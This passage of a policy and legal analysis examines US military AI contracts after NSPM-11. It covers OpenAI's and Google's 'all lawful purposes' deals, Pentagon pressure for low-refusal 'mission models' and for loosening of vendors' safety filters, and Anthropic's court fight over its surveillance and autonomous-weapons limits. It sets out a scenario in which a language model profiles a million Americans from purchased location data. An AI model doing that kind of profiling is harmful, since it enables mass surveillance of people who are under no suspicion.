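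The White House argues in the fact sheet that NSM-25 "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates" and left troops dependent on single suppliers. According to the memorandum's opening section, America's competitors deploy military AI with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties, while the public can trust the US military because an unbroken chain of command runs from elected leaders to the people who carry out a mission. On this view, a company that limits a lawful use of its AI interferes with a decision that voters gave to the President.

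The complaint about suppliers has some basis. Breaking Defense reports that Claude was the first commercial language model authorised for classified networks, and replacing a model that people already rely on takes time. But the White House does not explain how NSM-25 caused this dependence, and it gives no example of an ideological mandate. It was probably referring to the Framework's provisions on discrimination and bias.

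OODA Loop's *The AI National Security Memorandum Strengthens U.S. Competitive Edge* defends the memorandum as a change in emphasis. It argues that NSPM-11 remains concerned with security but judges it by whether operations succeed rather than whether staff have complied with procedures. The argument has some merit, because people can complete a risk assessment without making anything safer. It works best for errors that harm the mission, such as a targeting model that misses. It is weaker for abuses such as political surveillance, which an agency might consider a complete success.

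Nguyen also views NSPM-11 favourably. He thinks it requires both speed and safeguards, and he describes it as a way for the government to rely on technology that it did not design and cannot easily replace. Contracts and research partnerships reward companies for cooperating, and the threat of termination discourages them from keeping a means of switching systems off. He reads the surveillance prohibition as an immediate ban on unlawful domestic surveillance, but thinks the memorandum leaves open whether the laboratory, the executive branch, the courts or Congress decides what the ban covers. He recommends that Congress write the memorandum's main elements, including the surveillance ban, into defence and intelligence legislation.

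Shanahan and Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Biden-era policies, told Breaking Defense that NSPM-11 is a smaller break than its rhetoric suggests. Shanahan welcomed its provisions on testing, steerability and controllability, but warned that "speed without proper test and evaluation is a catastrophe waiting to happen". Their reading fits the parts of NSM-25 on buying AI and making sure it works, but it fits the bans and waiver reports poorly because those have disappeared.

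### Objections

EPIC's main criticism is that the White House asks agencies to respect constitutional rights without telling them how. EPIC finds no equivalent in NSPM-11 to the Framework's lists and required practices. The new governance policy could answer much of this criticism if it turns out to be strong. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI leaves Americans exposed, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

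Lawyers at Crowell & Moring, which advises contractors, expect the four pillars to become contract requirements and advise suppliers to watch for them, according to an alert republished by Mondaq. They also question the planned AI National Security Strategic Reserve, a pool of outside experts the government could call on. The White House has not explained how the reserve would work, and the lawyers wonder whether taking part could become an informal condition of doing business with the Pentagon.

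Horowitz, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, raised the most serious doubt, though he sees the policy as mostly continuous with the old one. He argued that holding officials accountable works only if the people enforcing the rules respect checks and balances, and that the White House had spent eighteen months acting as though executive power had no limits. He thought the same words about accountability and the rule of law would have been more reassuring from an earlier administration.

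## Company contracts that rely on the government's own rules

In 2024, OpenAI and Meta cited government commitments when they explained why they would supply national security agencies. By 2026, OpenAI and Google were signing Pentagon contracts that allowed any lawful use. The contracts set limits but left much of the interpretation to the Pentagon.

### Company statements in 2024

OpenAI's terms of service banned "military and warfare" use until 2024, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). On 24 October 2024, the day the White House released NSM-25, OpenAI (2024) called the memorandum an important step forward and wrote that the Framework opened the potential for more national security work, such as translation and logistics.

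But OpenAI's usage policies still prohibited anyone from using its technology to harm people, destroy property or develop weapons, and two of its teams reviewed each proposed national security use. The Framework gave OpenAI a reason to take on more government work but replaced none of its bans, so OpenAI was not yet deferring to the government's rules.

Meta went further the following month, when it opened its Llama models to US defence agencies and their contractors, making an exception to a usage policy that otherwise ruled out military work. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024) that one contractor, Scale AI, was adapting Llama to help plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. He also wrote that countries using AI for national security are responsible for doing so ethically and in line with international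 law. He cited the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding statement that the United States launched in 2023, but did not mention NSM-25 or the Framework.

Llama is an open model, so once an agency has copied it onto its own computers, Meta can't filter requests, see how officials use the model or switch it off. Meta was therefore relying almost entirely on the government's conduct, and the document it named is not binding. Meta's *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025) endorses the Trump administration's AI Action Plan for its support of open models, not as a limit on military use.

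### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed prototype agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Early in 2026 it wanted to extend them to classified networks, on terms ordered by Hegseth that allowed any lawful use. Anthropic refused, while OpenAI signed on 27 February after a few days of negotiation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the deal "definitely rushed".

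The public knows the terms mainly from OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the next day. OpenAI announced three "red lines" in the post and quoted part of the contract, which lets the Pentagon use the system for "all lawful purposes".

| Subject | OpenAI's red line | What the published contract wording bars | Rules named in the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | No use to direct them | Directing them independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control" | Directive 3000.09, dated 25 January 2023, for testing |
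| High-stakes decisions | No automated ones, such as "social credit" | Taking decisions that need a human's approval under the same rules | None |
| Surveillance | No mass domestic surveillance | "Unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information | Fourth Amendment, National Security Act of 1947, Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, Executive Order 12333, unnamed Pentagon directives |
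| Domestic law enforcement | None | Any use that the law does not permit | Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of troops as police |

OpenAI's red line on autonomous weapons is absolute, but the contract wording applies only if some other rule requires human control. Directive 3000.09 doesn't require it, since it lets approved weapons attack with no further action by an operator. US policy does keep a human in decisions to use nuclear weapons, so the clause would apply to those decisions. The Pentagon could argue that the clause doesn't restrict the use of a conventional drone that has passed the senior reviews.

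The contract's wording on high-stakes decisions works the same way. It bars the model from making decisions that existing rules require a person to approve, but it does not add an approval requirement where the rules have none.

The surveillance clause relies on the Fourth Amendment and the two statutes, which are hard to change, and on Executive Order 12333 and the Pentagon's directives, which are much easier to change. President Reagan signed the order in 1981, and it is the main presidential order on intelligence collection. The contract bars "unconstrained" monitoring, so it would presumably allow monitoring that follows these rules.

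Those rules have permitted broad surveillance in the past. Laperruque (2026) notes in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* that the government collected Americans' phone records in bulk for a decade under the surveillance act's provision on business records. Jake Laperruque, a surveillance law specialist at the Center for Democracy and Technology, was writing in a personal capacity.

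### The surveillance amendment

The published wording on intelligence activities covered only "private information", which might not have included location or browsing records that companies sell, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The law does not fully cover data that agencies buy. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and some users boycotted OpenAI. On 2 March, OpenAI announced additional wording.

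Under the new wording, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". A second sentence states the Pentagon's understanding that this prohibits deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including through data it has bought.

The amendment covers a kind of data that the first version arguably missed, but the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" exclude a lot. Laperruque gives the example of US Special Operations Command, which bought location data generated by a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1% of them were Americans, the military acquired location data on nearly a million Americans, and it could say that it had not done so intentionally. The government has also long argued that "surveillance" means collecting communications, not searching messages it already holds. The contract's use of "tracking" and "monitoring"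 might cover such searches, but OpenAI has not published definitions of either word.

The new clause opens with the phrase "consistent with applicable laws". Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, writes that this phrase could either reinforce the ban or limit it to what the law already forbids. She thinks the structure of the published wording favours the second reading, because OpenAI defined its limits using rules that the Pentagon interprets. She says Anthropic wanted outright prohibitions that the company could enforce.

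OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services. The two sentences of new wording do not include that promise. OpenAI wrote that serving those agencies would require a new agreement, but Altman described what was needed as "a follow-on modification" to the existing contract, which the two sides could make with much less attention. Laperruque asks whether an intelligence agency could get another part of the Pentagon to run its requests, or use the model through a joint task force.

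Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept (2026) that he was "not confident in the language at all" and did not believe parts of it. He co-founded Public First, a political group that Anthropic partly funds.

### The safeguards OpenAI kept

OpenAI deferred to government rules in the contract's wording, but it kept several developer safeguards. It runs the model only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices (computers in the field, such as those aboard a drone). It also says it keeps full discretion over its "safety stack", the filters and other controls around the model, including the classifiers it runs and updates. Engineers with security clearances help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers are also involved.

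OpenAI argues that its model cannot power fully autonomous weapons because they would need to run it on an edge device. That is true of a drone that must keep working when an enemy jams its radio. But under Directive 3000.09, a weapon is autonomous if it selects its own targets, wherever the computer is. A drone with a working radio link could send video to a data centre and receive its targets from a model there. Only the filters and OpenAI's staff could then prevent this use.

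Tillipman thinks the safety stack may be the most meaningful protection in the deal, since a filter can stop a use as it happens. But she sees it as unresolved whether the contract's permission for all lawful purposes overrides a filter that blocks a lawful use. She thinks the order against restrictive usage policies in Hegseth's strategy could reasonably be read to include filters. Altman told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions". He hoped that good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them".

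NSPM-11 put more pressure on this arrangement three months later. Its clause against companies disabling systems probably covers filters like OpenAI's. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has asked OpenAI to change the arrangement.

The Pentagon has at least tried to reduce refusals by AI models. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (The Intercept, 2026) reports that documents released in a lawsuit include a version of OpenAI's contract that requires "mission models" with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed this wording in a draft and removed it when OpenAI objected. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and eventually said it was not the final version.

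The Pentagon also denies that the phrase appears in any active contract with OpenAI. Both parties may well be right, but as of early September neither had released the final text. The version that OpenAI signed on 27 February has a section with the same heading on mission models, but the government blacked out everything below it.

### Fixed and moving references

A contract can refer to an outside rule in two ways. A fixed reference adopts the rule as it stood on a certain date, so later changes to the rule do not alter the contract. A moving reference adopts the version in force when a question about it comes up. Drafters often signal a fixed reference with a date and a moving one with words such as "as amended".

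If a contract refers to an agency's own directive as amended over time, the agency can loosen the contract without asking the supplier, but if the contract fixes the version of the directive, the agency needs the supplier's consent to loosen it. The difference matters to a developer that defers to an easily changed rule, such as a Pentagon directive.

OpenAI says its contract refers to the surveillance and autonomous weapons laws and policies "as they exist today", so the Pentagon's use of the system must meet current standards even if the rules change. The published wording supports this only in part. It includes a date for Directive 3000.09 but not for Executive Order 12333, "applicable DoD directives" or "Department policy". The phrase "as they exist today" comes from OpenAI's explanation, not from the contract wording it quoted. An unpublished clause may tie all of these references to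 the current versions.

### Directive 3000.09 after a replacement

Suppose the Pentagon, in the update NSPM-11 ordered, replaces the 2023 directive with one that abolishes the senior reviews and lets the services test AI in simulations instead of realistic conditions. The Army then wants OpenAI's model, running in the cloud, to pick targets for the tank-hunting drone in the earlier example.

The contract requires rigorous verification, validation and testing of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, to ensure that they work in realistic environments before deployment. It cites "DoD Directive 3000.09 (dtd 25 January 2023)" for this requirement.

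The Army could read this as a reference that changes when the directive does. It would argue that "per" only explains where the requirement came from, so the requirement ended with the old directive. It could add that the contract allows all lawful purposes, and that the Pentagon is unlikely to have let a supplier hold it to a policy it had abandoned. On this reading, simulated tests are enough.

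OpenAI would answer that the date has no purpose unless it fixes which version of the directive applies. The contract also states the testing requirement in its own words, so the requirement can apply even without the directive. OpenAI published its interpretation the day after signing, when the Pentagon could have objected. On this reading, the Army must still test the drone's AI properly before using it. This seems the better reading of the sentence, though a clause that outsiders have not seen could change that.

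Even so, a fixed reference would preserve less than OpenAI's explanation suggests. The sentence covers testing but does not mention approval by the three senior officials. If the new directive abolished their reviews, OpenAI would have to argue that "per" brings the whole 2023 directive into the contract, which is a weak argument. If that argument succeeded, the contract would also include the old directive's exemptions and the deputy secretary's power to waive the reviews.

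The sentence on human control is harder for OpenAI because it refers to "Department policy" without a date. A judge who compared the two sentences could conclude that the parties knew how to specify a version and chose not to here. If the Pentagon dropped a policy requiring human control over some weapon, the limit on OpenAI's model would disappear too. A stricter policy would extend the limit.

Even if a contract fixes the text of a rule, the government can still change how it interprets that text. Tillipman says OpenAI and the Pentagon agree on what the Fourth Amendment requires only as long as the government's interpretation stays the same. Laperruque points to the Justice Department's secret memos of 2001, which approved dragnet surveillance and torture on reasoning that the department later disowned. Officials treated the memos as law for years, although the Constitution had not changed.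 He asks how OpenAI would respond to a legal opinion that no court has reviewed.

Tillipman's other concern is what OpenAI could do about a breach. Under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier in a dispute typically has to keep working and seek money later. The Pentagon often buys prototypes through looser "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the Contract Disputes Act and leave a supplier with only the remedies it negotiated. When she wrote in March, OpenAI had not said which kind of contract it had signed. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists OpenAI's original 2025 award as an other transaction agreement, and The Intercept's documents show that the February deal amended it. OpenAI therefore probably has only the remedies it negotiated, which the public cannot read.

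OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. But it would first have to learn of the breach, and ending the contract would not undo a strike. Tillipman cites reporting that the administration was prepared to use government powers to keep Claude if Anthropic tried to withdraw it, so a supplier might not be able to leave during a war. According to HigherGov, the agreement runs to 15 June 2027, after which the Pentagon could ask for a successor with a new date or no date.

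### Google, xAI and the other suppliers

The Pentagon reached a classified agreement with Google in late April 2026. The news site The Information first reported that the agreement lets the Pentagon use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* adds that the full details of the contract are classified, so the public knows its terms mostly from people who have spoken to journalists.

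According to those reports, the two sides agreed that the Pentagon should not use Google's AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". If the final phrase applies to both uses, domestic mass surveillance with enough oversight would be acceptable. "Appropriate" is a flexible word, and it is also central to Directive 3000.09. The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* reports that the contract gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making".

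Google also gave up more control over its filters than OpenAI says it did. It agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Its deal therefore defers to the government more clearly than OpenAI's. OpenAI can at least try to enforce its red lines with a filter, but Google would have to help loosen the filters that enforce its red lines if the Pentagon asked.

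Google can still choose which projects it joins. In February it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, Tom's Hardware reported. No contract term can override a company's refusal to build something, but refusing doesn't restrict what the Pentagon does with models it already has.

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies for "lawful operational use" on its Impact Level 6 and 7 networks, which handle classified information. The companies were Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the chipmaker Nvidia, the start-up Reflection, and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The Pentagon later added Oracle, according to Financial Express' *US military reaches deals with OpenAI, Google and other 5 tech companies*. OpenAI said its agreement was the one it had already announced.

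| Supplier | Permitted use | Known limits | Control of the filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "All lawful purposes" | The contract wording it published | OpenAI, by its own account |
| Google | "Any lawful government purpose" | Reported wording on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons | Google adjusts them when the government asks |
| SpaceX (xAI) | "Lawful operational use" | None public | Not public |
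| Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Reflection, Oracle | "Lawful operational use" | None public | Not public |

One of the seven companies has a contract that calls for human oversight when its AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously, and for uses consistent with constitutional rights and civil liberties. Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) attributes this to a person familiar with the agreement and does not name the company. Nvidia and Reflection make open models, so they may have as little control as Meta over a copy once the Pentagon has installed it.

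*Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (Noury, 2026) reports that the Pentagon did not immediately answer a question about the financial terms and gave little detail about how it would use the tools. Nobody outside the government and the companies can check whether the other contracts cite Directive 3000.09, whether any such reference is fixed to one version of the directive, or what a supplier may do about a breach.

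The Intercept's lawsuit has produced more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. OpenAI's amendment of 27 February contains a section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. The documents released for Google and xAI have no such section, but this is weak evidence that their terms differ from OpenAI's, because the government has not yet released those companies' classified-network contracts.

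The documents show that the companies advise the Pentagon on the policies they rely on. All four of the 2025 agreements commit the developers to comment on the Pentagon's AI strategies, forecast risks and take part in exercises. Google was also to lead seminars on responsible AI. This gives developers some influence over future rules but no power to insist on them. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told The Intercept that it was a conflict of interest for companies to assess the risks of their own products.

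The Pentagon has since come to depend more on these suppliers. It added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to its general AI portal on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). As of 11 September, it was poised to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

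## Anthropic's refusal and the court rulings

Anthropic supplied Claude to the Pentagon under its own usage limits and refused to replace them with a term allowing any lawful use. The Pentagon then excluded the company from its supply chain under two statutes. One federal court overturned the first exclusion, and another upheld the second. The facts below come mostly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin separated the agreed facts from the disputed ones.

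### The two limits Anthropic kept

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon has run a version for national security users, Claude Gov, since March 2025. Anthropic wrote a looser usage policy for the Pentagon than for ordinary customers. By January 2026 it let officials use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, carry out offensive cyber operations and do some kinds of intelligence collection. But it had always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a danger at the time, and gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance while they were in force.

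In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its general AI portal. It told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. From December until early March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.

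Anthropic mainly objected that lawful use is too broad a standard. It argued that AI changes what surveillance of Americans can achieve "in ways that existing law was not written to address". It also worried that Claude might gather more information about Americans than the official using it intended.

Anthropic wanted the weapons limit because it believed Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. Amodei wrote in January that the proposed limits were based on knowledge of how the models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing how the Pentagon runs operations. The tests under Directive 3000.09 might expose such failures, but Pentagon officials decide how many are acceptable. Anthropic's limit would have applied regardless of their decision.

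Neither limit gave Anthropic any control over Claude Gov. Judge Lin found that the usage policy was purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what officials typed or shut the model down. A monitoring tool in Claude Gov recorded risk scores, but Anthropic could not read them and the tool could not block anything. Anthropic therefore depended on the Pentagon to keep its promise, and would have had trouble finding out if the Pentagon broke it.

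### Data that agencies can buy

The main example of a lawful use that worries critics is analyzing data that agencies buy. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the police generally need a warrant to get a week of someone's phone location records from the phone company. Many phone apps collect similar records, which brokers sell. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant to buy such data. The Pentagon's manual on intelligence activities counts information that the public can buy as publicly available.

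Suppose an agency buys a year of location records for a million Americans. An analyst might need two hours to work out where one person sleeps, worships and sees a doctor, and whom they meet. Profiling everyone would take about a thousand analysts working for a year. Few agencies would commit that much labor to people they have no reason to suspect, so the amount of work protects most of them. A language model with enough computing power could write the profiles in days. The agency would have tapped no phones, and on its own reading of the law it would not need a judge's approval.

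Under an "any lawful use" term, the agency could run this project if its lawyers approved. A ban on mass surveillance of Americans should rule it out whatever the lawyers concluded, though the two sides might still argue over what "mass" means. OpenAI's March amendment mentions purchased data, but only for deliberate surveillance.

Agencies have their own rules on purchased data. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Wyden that its staff needed special permission to search the American part of its location data, and had received it five times in two and a half years. This is a real safeguard, but agencies can relax such rules without asking a court or Congress.

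### The Pentagon's reasons

Pentagon officials argued that existing law and policy already covered both uses. The Fourth Amendment and the surveillance statutes limit spying on Americans, and Directive 3000.09 governs autonomous weapons. The Pentagon has also said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. On this view, Anthropic's limits would not prevent anything the government planned to do, and would give a private company a say in what the rules mean.

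The argument also applies to purchased data. Marketers and foreign governments can buy the same location records as the US military, so it would be odd if the military were the only buyer whose software could not analyse them. If Congress thinks the purchases are wrong, it can prohibit them for all agencies and suppliers.

The Pentagon's other main reason was that a supplier should not have a veto over lawful operations. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. An officer under missile attack cannot wait for that call. Judge Lin noted that the call was part of an offer to allow exceptions, and found no evidence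 that Anthropic had sought any other say in operations.

Michael also pointed to a conversation in which an Anthropic executive, speaking with another supplier, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. But a commander might reasonably worry about what would happen if the company objected to a later one.

Both arguments rested on a concern about trust. Nobody can fully inspect a large model, and Michael warned that a supplier hostile to a mission could alter the next version in ways that were hard to detect. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, made a more moderate case. Thayer (2026) wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that a supplier that keeps control over lawful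 uses of a critical system creates "operational uncertainty". The difficulty grows with the number of suppliers, since planners would have to track a different list of banned uses for each model.

If the government's rules already prohibited both uses, the Pentagon would have lost little by repeating the prohibitions in a contract. It refused because Anthropic's terms went further. They would have stayed in place even if Pentagon lawyers read the law narrowly or Hegseth rewrote the directive, and Anthropic would have had a say in what they meant. Michael complained that the terms would constrain the Pentagon "beyond what is in the law", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that existing rules covered the same ground. Still, a vague contract term can go too far. "Mass surveillance" has no settled legal definition, and a supplier might apply it to a counter-terrorism programme that courts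 have approved.

### Two designations under two statutes

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

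On 3 March, Hegseth made the designation formal under two procurement statutes. Anthropic challenged both on 9 March, in different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What conduct counts | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
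| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Judge Lin set the designation aside on 27 August 2026 | The court upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September 2026 |
| Why the court thought the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because of a contract dispute |
| Did the Constitution require advance notice? | Yes | No |

### The California ruling

Judge Lin held that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252. Congress wrote that statute to stop hidden sabotage, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. By the time she ruled, the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could disable or alter a model already in use. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and relied instead on its lack of trust in Anthropic.

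She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. Michael's memorandum justifying the designation cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Other evidence suggested that officials did not believe Anthropic was a saboteur. Hegseth had threatened days earlier to treat the company as essential to national security. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

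Several of her findings concern whether the government followed its own rules. Section 3252 requires the secretary to explain to Congress which less intrusive measures he considered, but Hegseth sent committees six identical letters without that explanation. Pentagon regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract. Government lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no statutory authority to bar military contractors from all business with Anthropic.

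During a dispute about whether a company should trust the Pentagon to stay within the law, the defence secretary issued an order that the government's lawyers would not defend in court. The order concerned procurement, and other officials might be more careful about surveillance or weapons. But Anthropic could get the order overturned only because Hegseth had published it, the company stood to lose billions of dollars, and statutes let it sue. A person whose location records an agency has bought will usually have no published order to challenge, no comparable financial loss, and no statute that lets them sue.

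Judge Lin did not give Anthropic everything it asked for. She rejected a claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier and to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully. She did not rule on whether existing law adequately limits AI surveillance.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, was less sympathetic, and on 8 April it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial management of military AI supply during a war. But at the May hearing, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach", as Whitford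 (2026) reported in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion on 25 September. According to a legal summary in the National Law Review, he held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude's design and operation by training it not to perform certain tasks. He rejected the argument that "manipulate" implies a bad motive, as "sabotage" does. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic's petition for rehearing quotes the majority as writing that the statute "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

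The majority accepted that Judge Lin had reasonably found no hostile intent, but held that section 4713 did not require hostile intent. It also upheld Hegseth's finding that no less drastic measure would work, because reviewing Claude's uses system by system would have been slow and uncertain. On the First Amendment, the majority reasoned that the Pentagon had kept doing business with Anthropic through years of the company's public advocacy on AI safety, and broke with it only when it refused the contract term.

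Judge Henderson dissented. She argued that "otherwise manipulate", like the words around it, should cover only deceptive or subversive acts, and that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced contract restrictions the government disliked. The Clearinghouse reports that she thought Anthropic did fall within the definition, but this is almost certainly a mistake, because Anthropic cites her dissent in support of its petition.

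The majority's reading covers many companies besides Anthropic. The National Law Review's contributors note that the government could designate a software company because the company can push updates or cut off customers who don't pay. Every major AI developer also trains its models to refuse some requests. The Pentagon must still find that an exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, but the court deferred heavily to Hegseth on both points.

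### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, Foretek (2026) reported in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

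On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). As of 4 December 2026, the court does not appear to have decided whether to rehear the case, so the section 4713 designation remains in force.

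### What a supplier can still refuse

A developer can still criticise the Pentagon's AI policy. The California ruling protects that speech directly, and the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic because the judges thought the company's speech had not caused the exclusion.

A developer can also decline to sell to the Pentagon, but it may be unable to withdraw what it has already delivered. Hegseth ordered Anthropic to keep providing its services for up to six months, and the President threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the transition. The Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a reposted news story.

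Staying a supplier while keeping a limit that goes beyond the law is much harder. The Pentagon can reject the limit, and under the D.C. Circuit's ruling it can also keep the developer's models out of other contractors' Pentagon work. The ban covers products used "as part of the performance of" a contract. Lawyers are unsure whether that includes products such as a contractor's accounting software that runs on Claude. Contributors to the National Law Review expect some firms to drop Anthropic altogether to be safe.

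The ruling also changes which developer safeguards are risky to keep. Refusals trained into a model before delivery had seemed the most likely to survive NSPM-11, but the D.C. Circuit has now treated that kind of training as grounds for exclusion. A limit that exists only in a contract may be safer because it does not change how the product works, but Henderson's dissent suggests that the majority's reasoning could also apply to contract terms. OpenAI's filters do change how its product works, but they are safe for now because the Pentagon agreed to them.

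The ruling, Hegseth's order on contract terms and NSPM-11's termination clause have together made deferring to the government nearly a condition of doing business with the Pentagon. A supplier can still bargain over which government rules the contract names, whether it specifies which dated versions apply, and who runs the filters. These terms matter, but none of them adds a ban beyond those the Pentagon already accepts.

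Anthropic could afford to refuse. It told the California court that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, yet it went public in November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. A start-up that sells mainly to the military could not take that risk. The day after the listing, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk because it barred uses such as battlefield management and weapons development. Neither ban is one of the two limits Anthropic had insisted on keeping, although he may have been thinking of its older policy.

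Refusing also does little to prevent the uses that Anthropic objected to, because the Pentagon has at least eight other suppliers for its classified networks. An agency that wanted to profile a million Americans from purchased location data could use another company's model, unless that company's contract prohibited it.

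## Earlier presidential limits and what the next president did

A developer that defers to a presidential rule relies on later presidents to keep it. By 2014, presidents had set similar limits on drone strikes, landmines, interrogation and the collection of foreigners' data. The White House has changed party three times since then, and presidents rewrote the drone and landmine rules after each change. The ban on abusive interrogation has lasted since 2009, and limits on collecting foreigners' data have lasted in some form since 2014.

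### Drone strikes

President Obama greatly expanded the use of armed drones against suspected terrorists, including in countries where the United States was not fighting a recognised war. Siemion (2017) recounts in *Presidential Policy Guidance* that Obama's officials pushed to write formal rules before the 2012 election because they feared handing the programme to Mitt Romney without any. After Obama won, the work slowed, and he signed the rules on 22 May 2013.

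The limits in the guidance applied outside "areas of active hostilities", a phrase the guidance did not define. Outside those areas, the CIA or the military could kill only someone who posed a "continuing, imminent threat to U.S. persons" and whom they could not feasibly capture. They also needed near certainty that the target was present and that they would not hurt any non-combatants.

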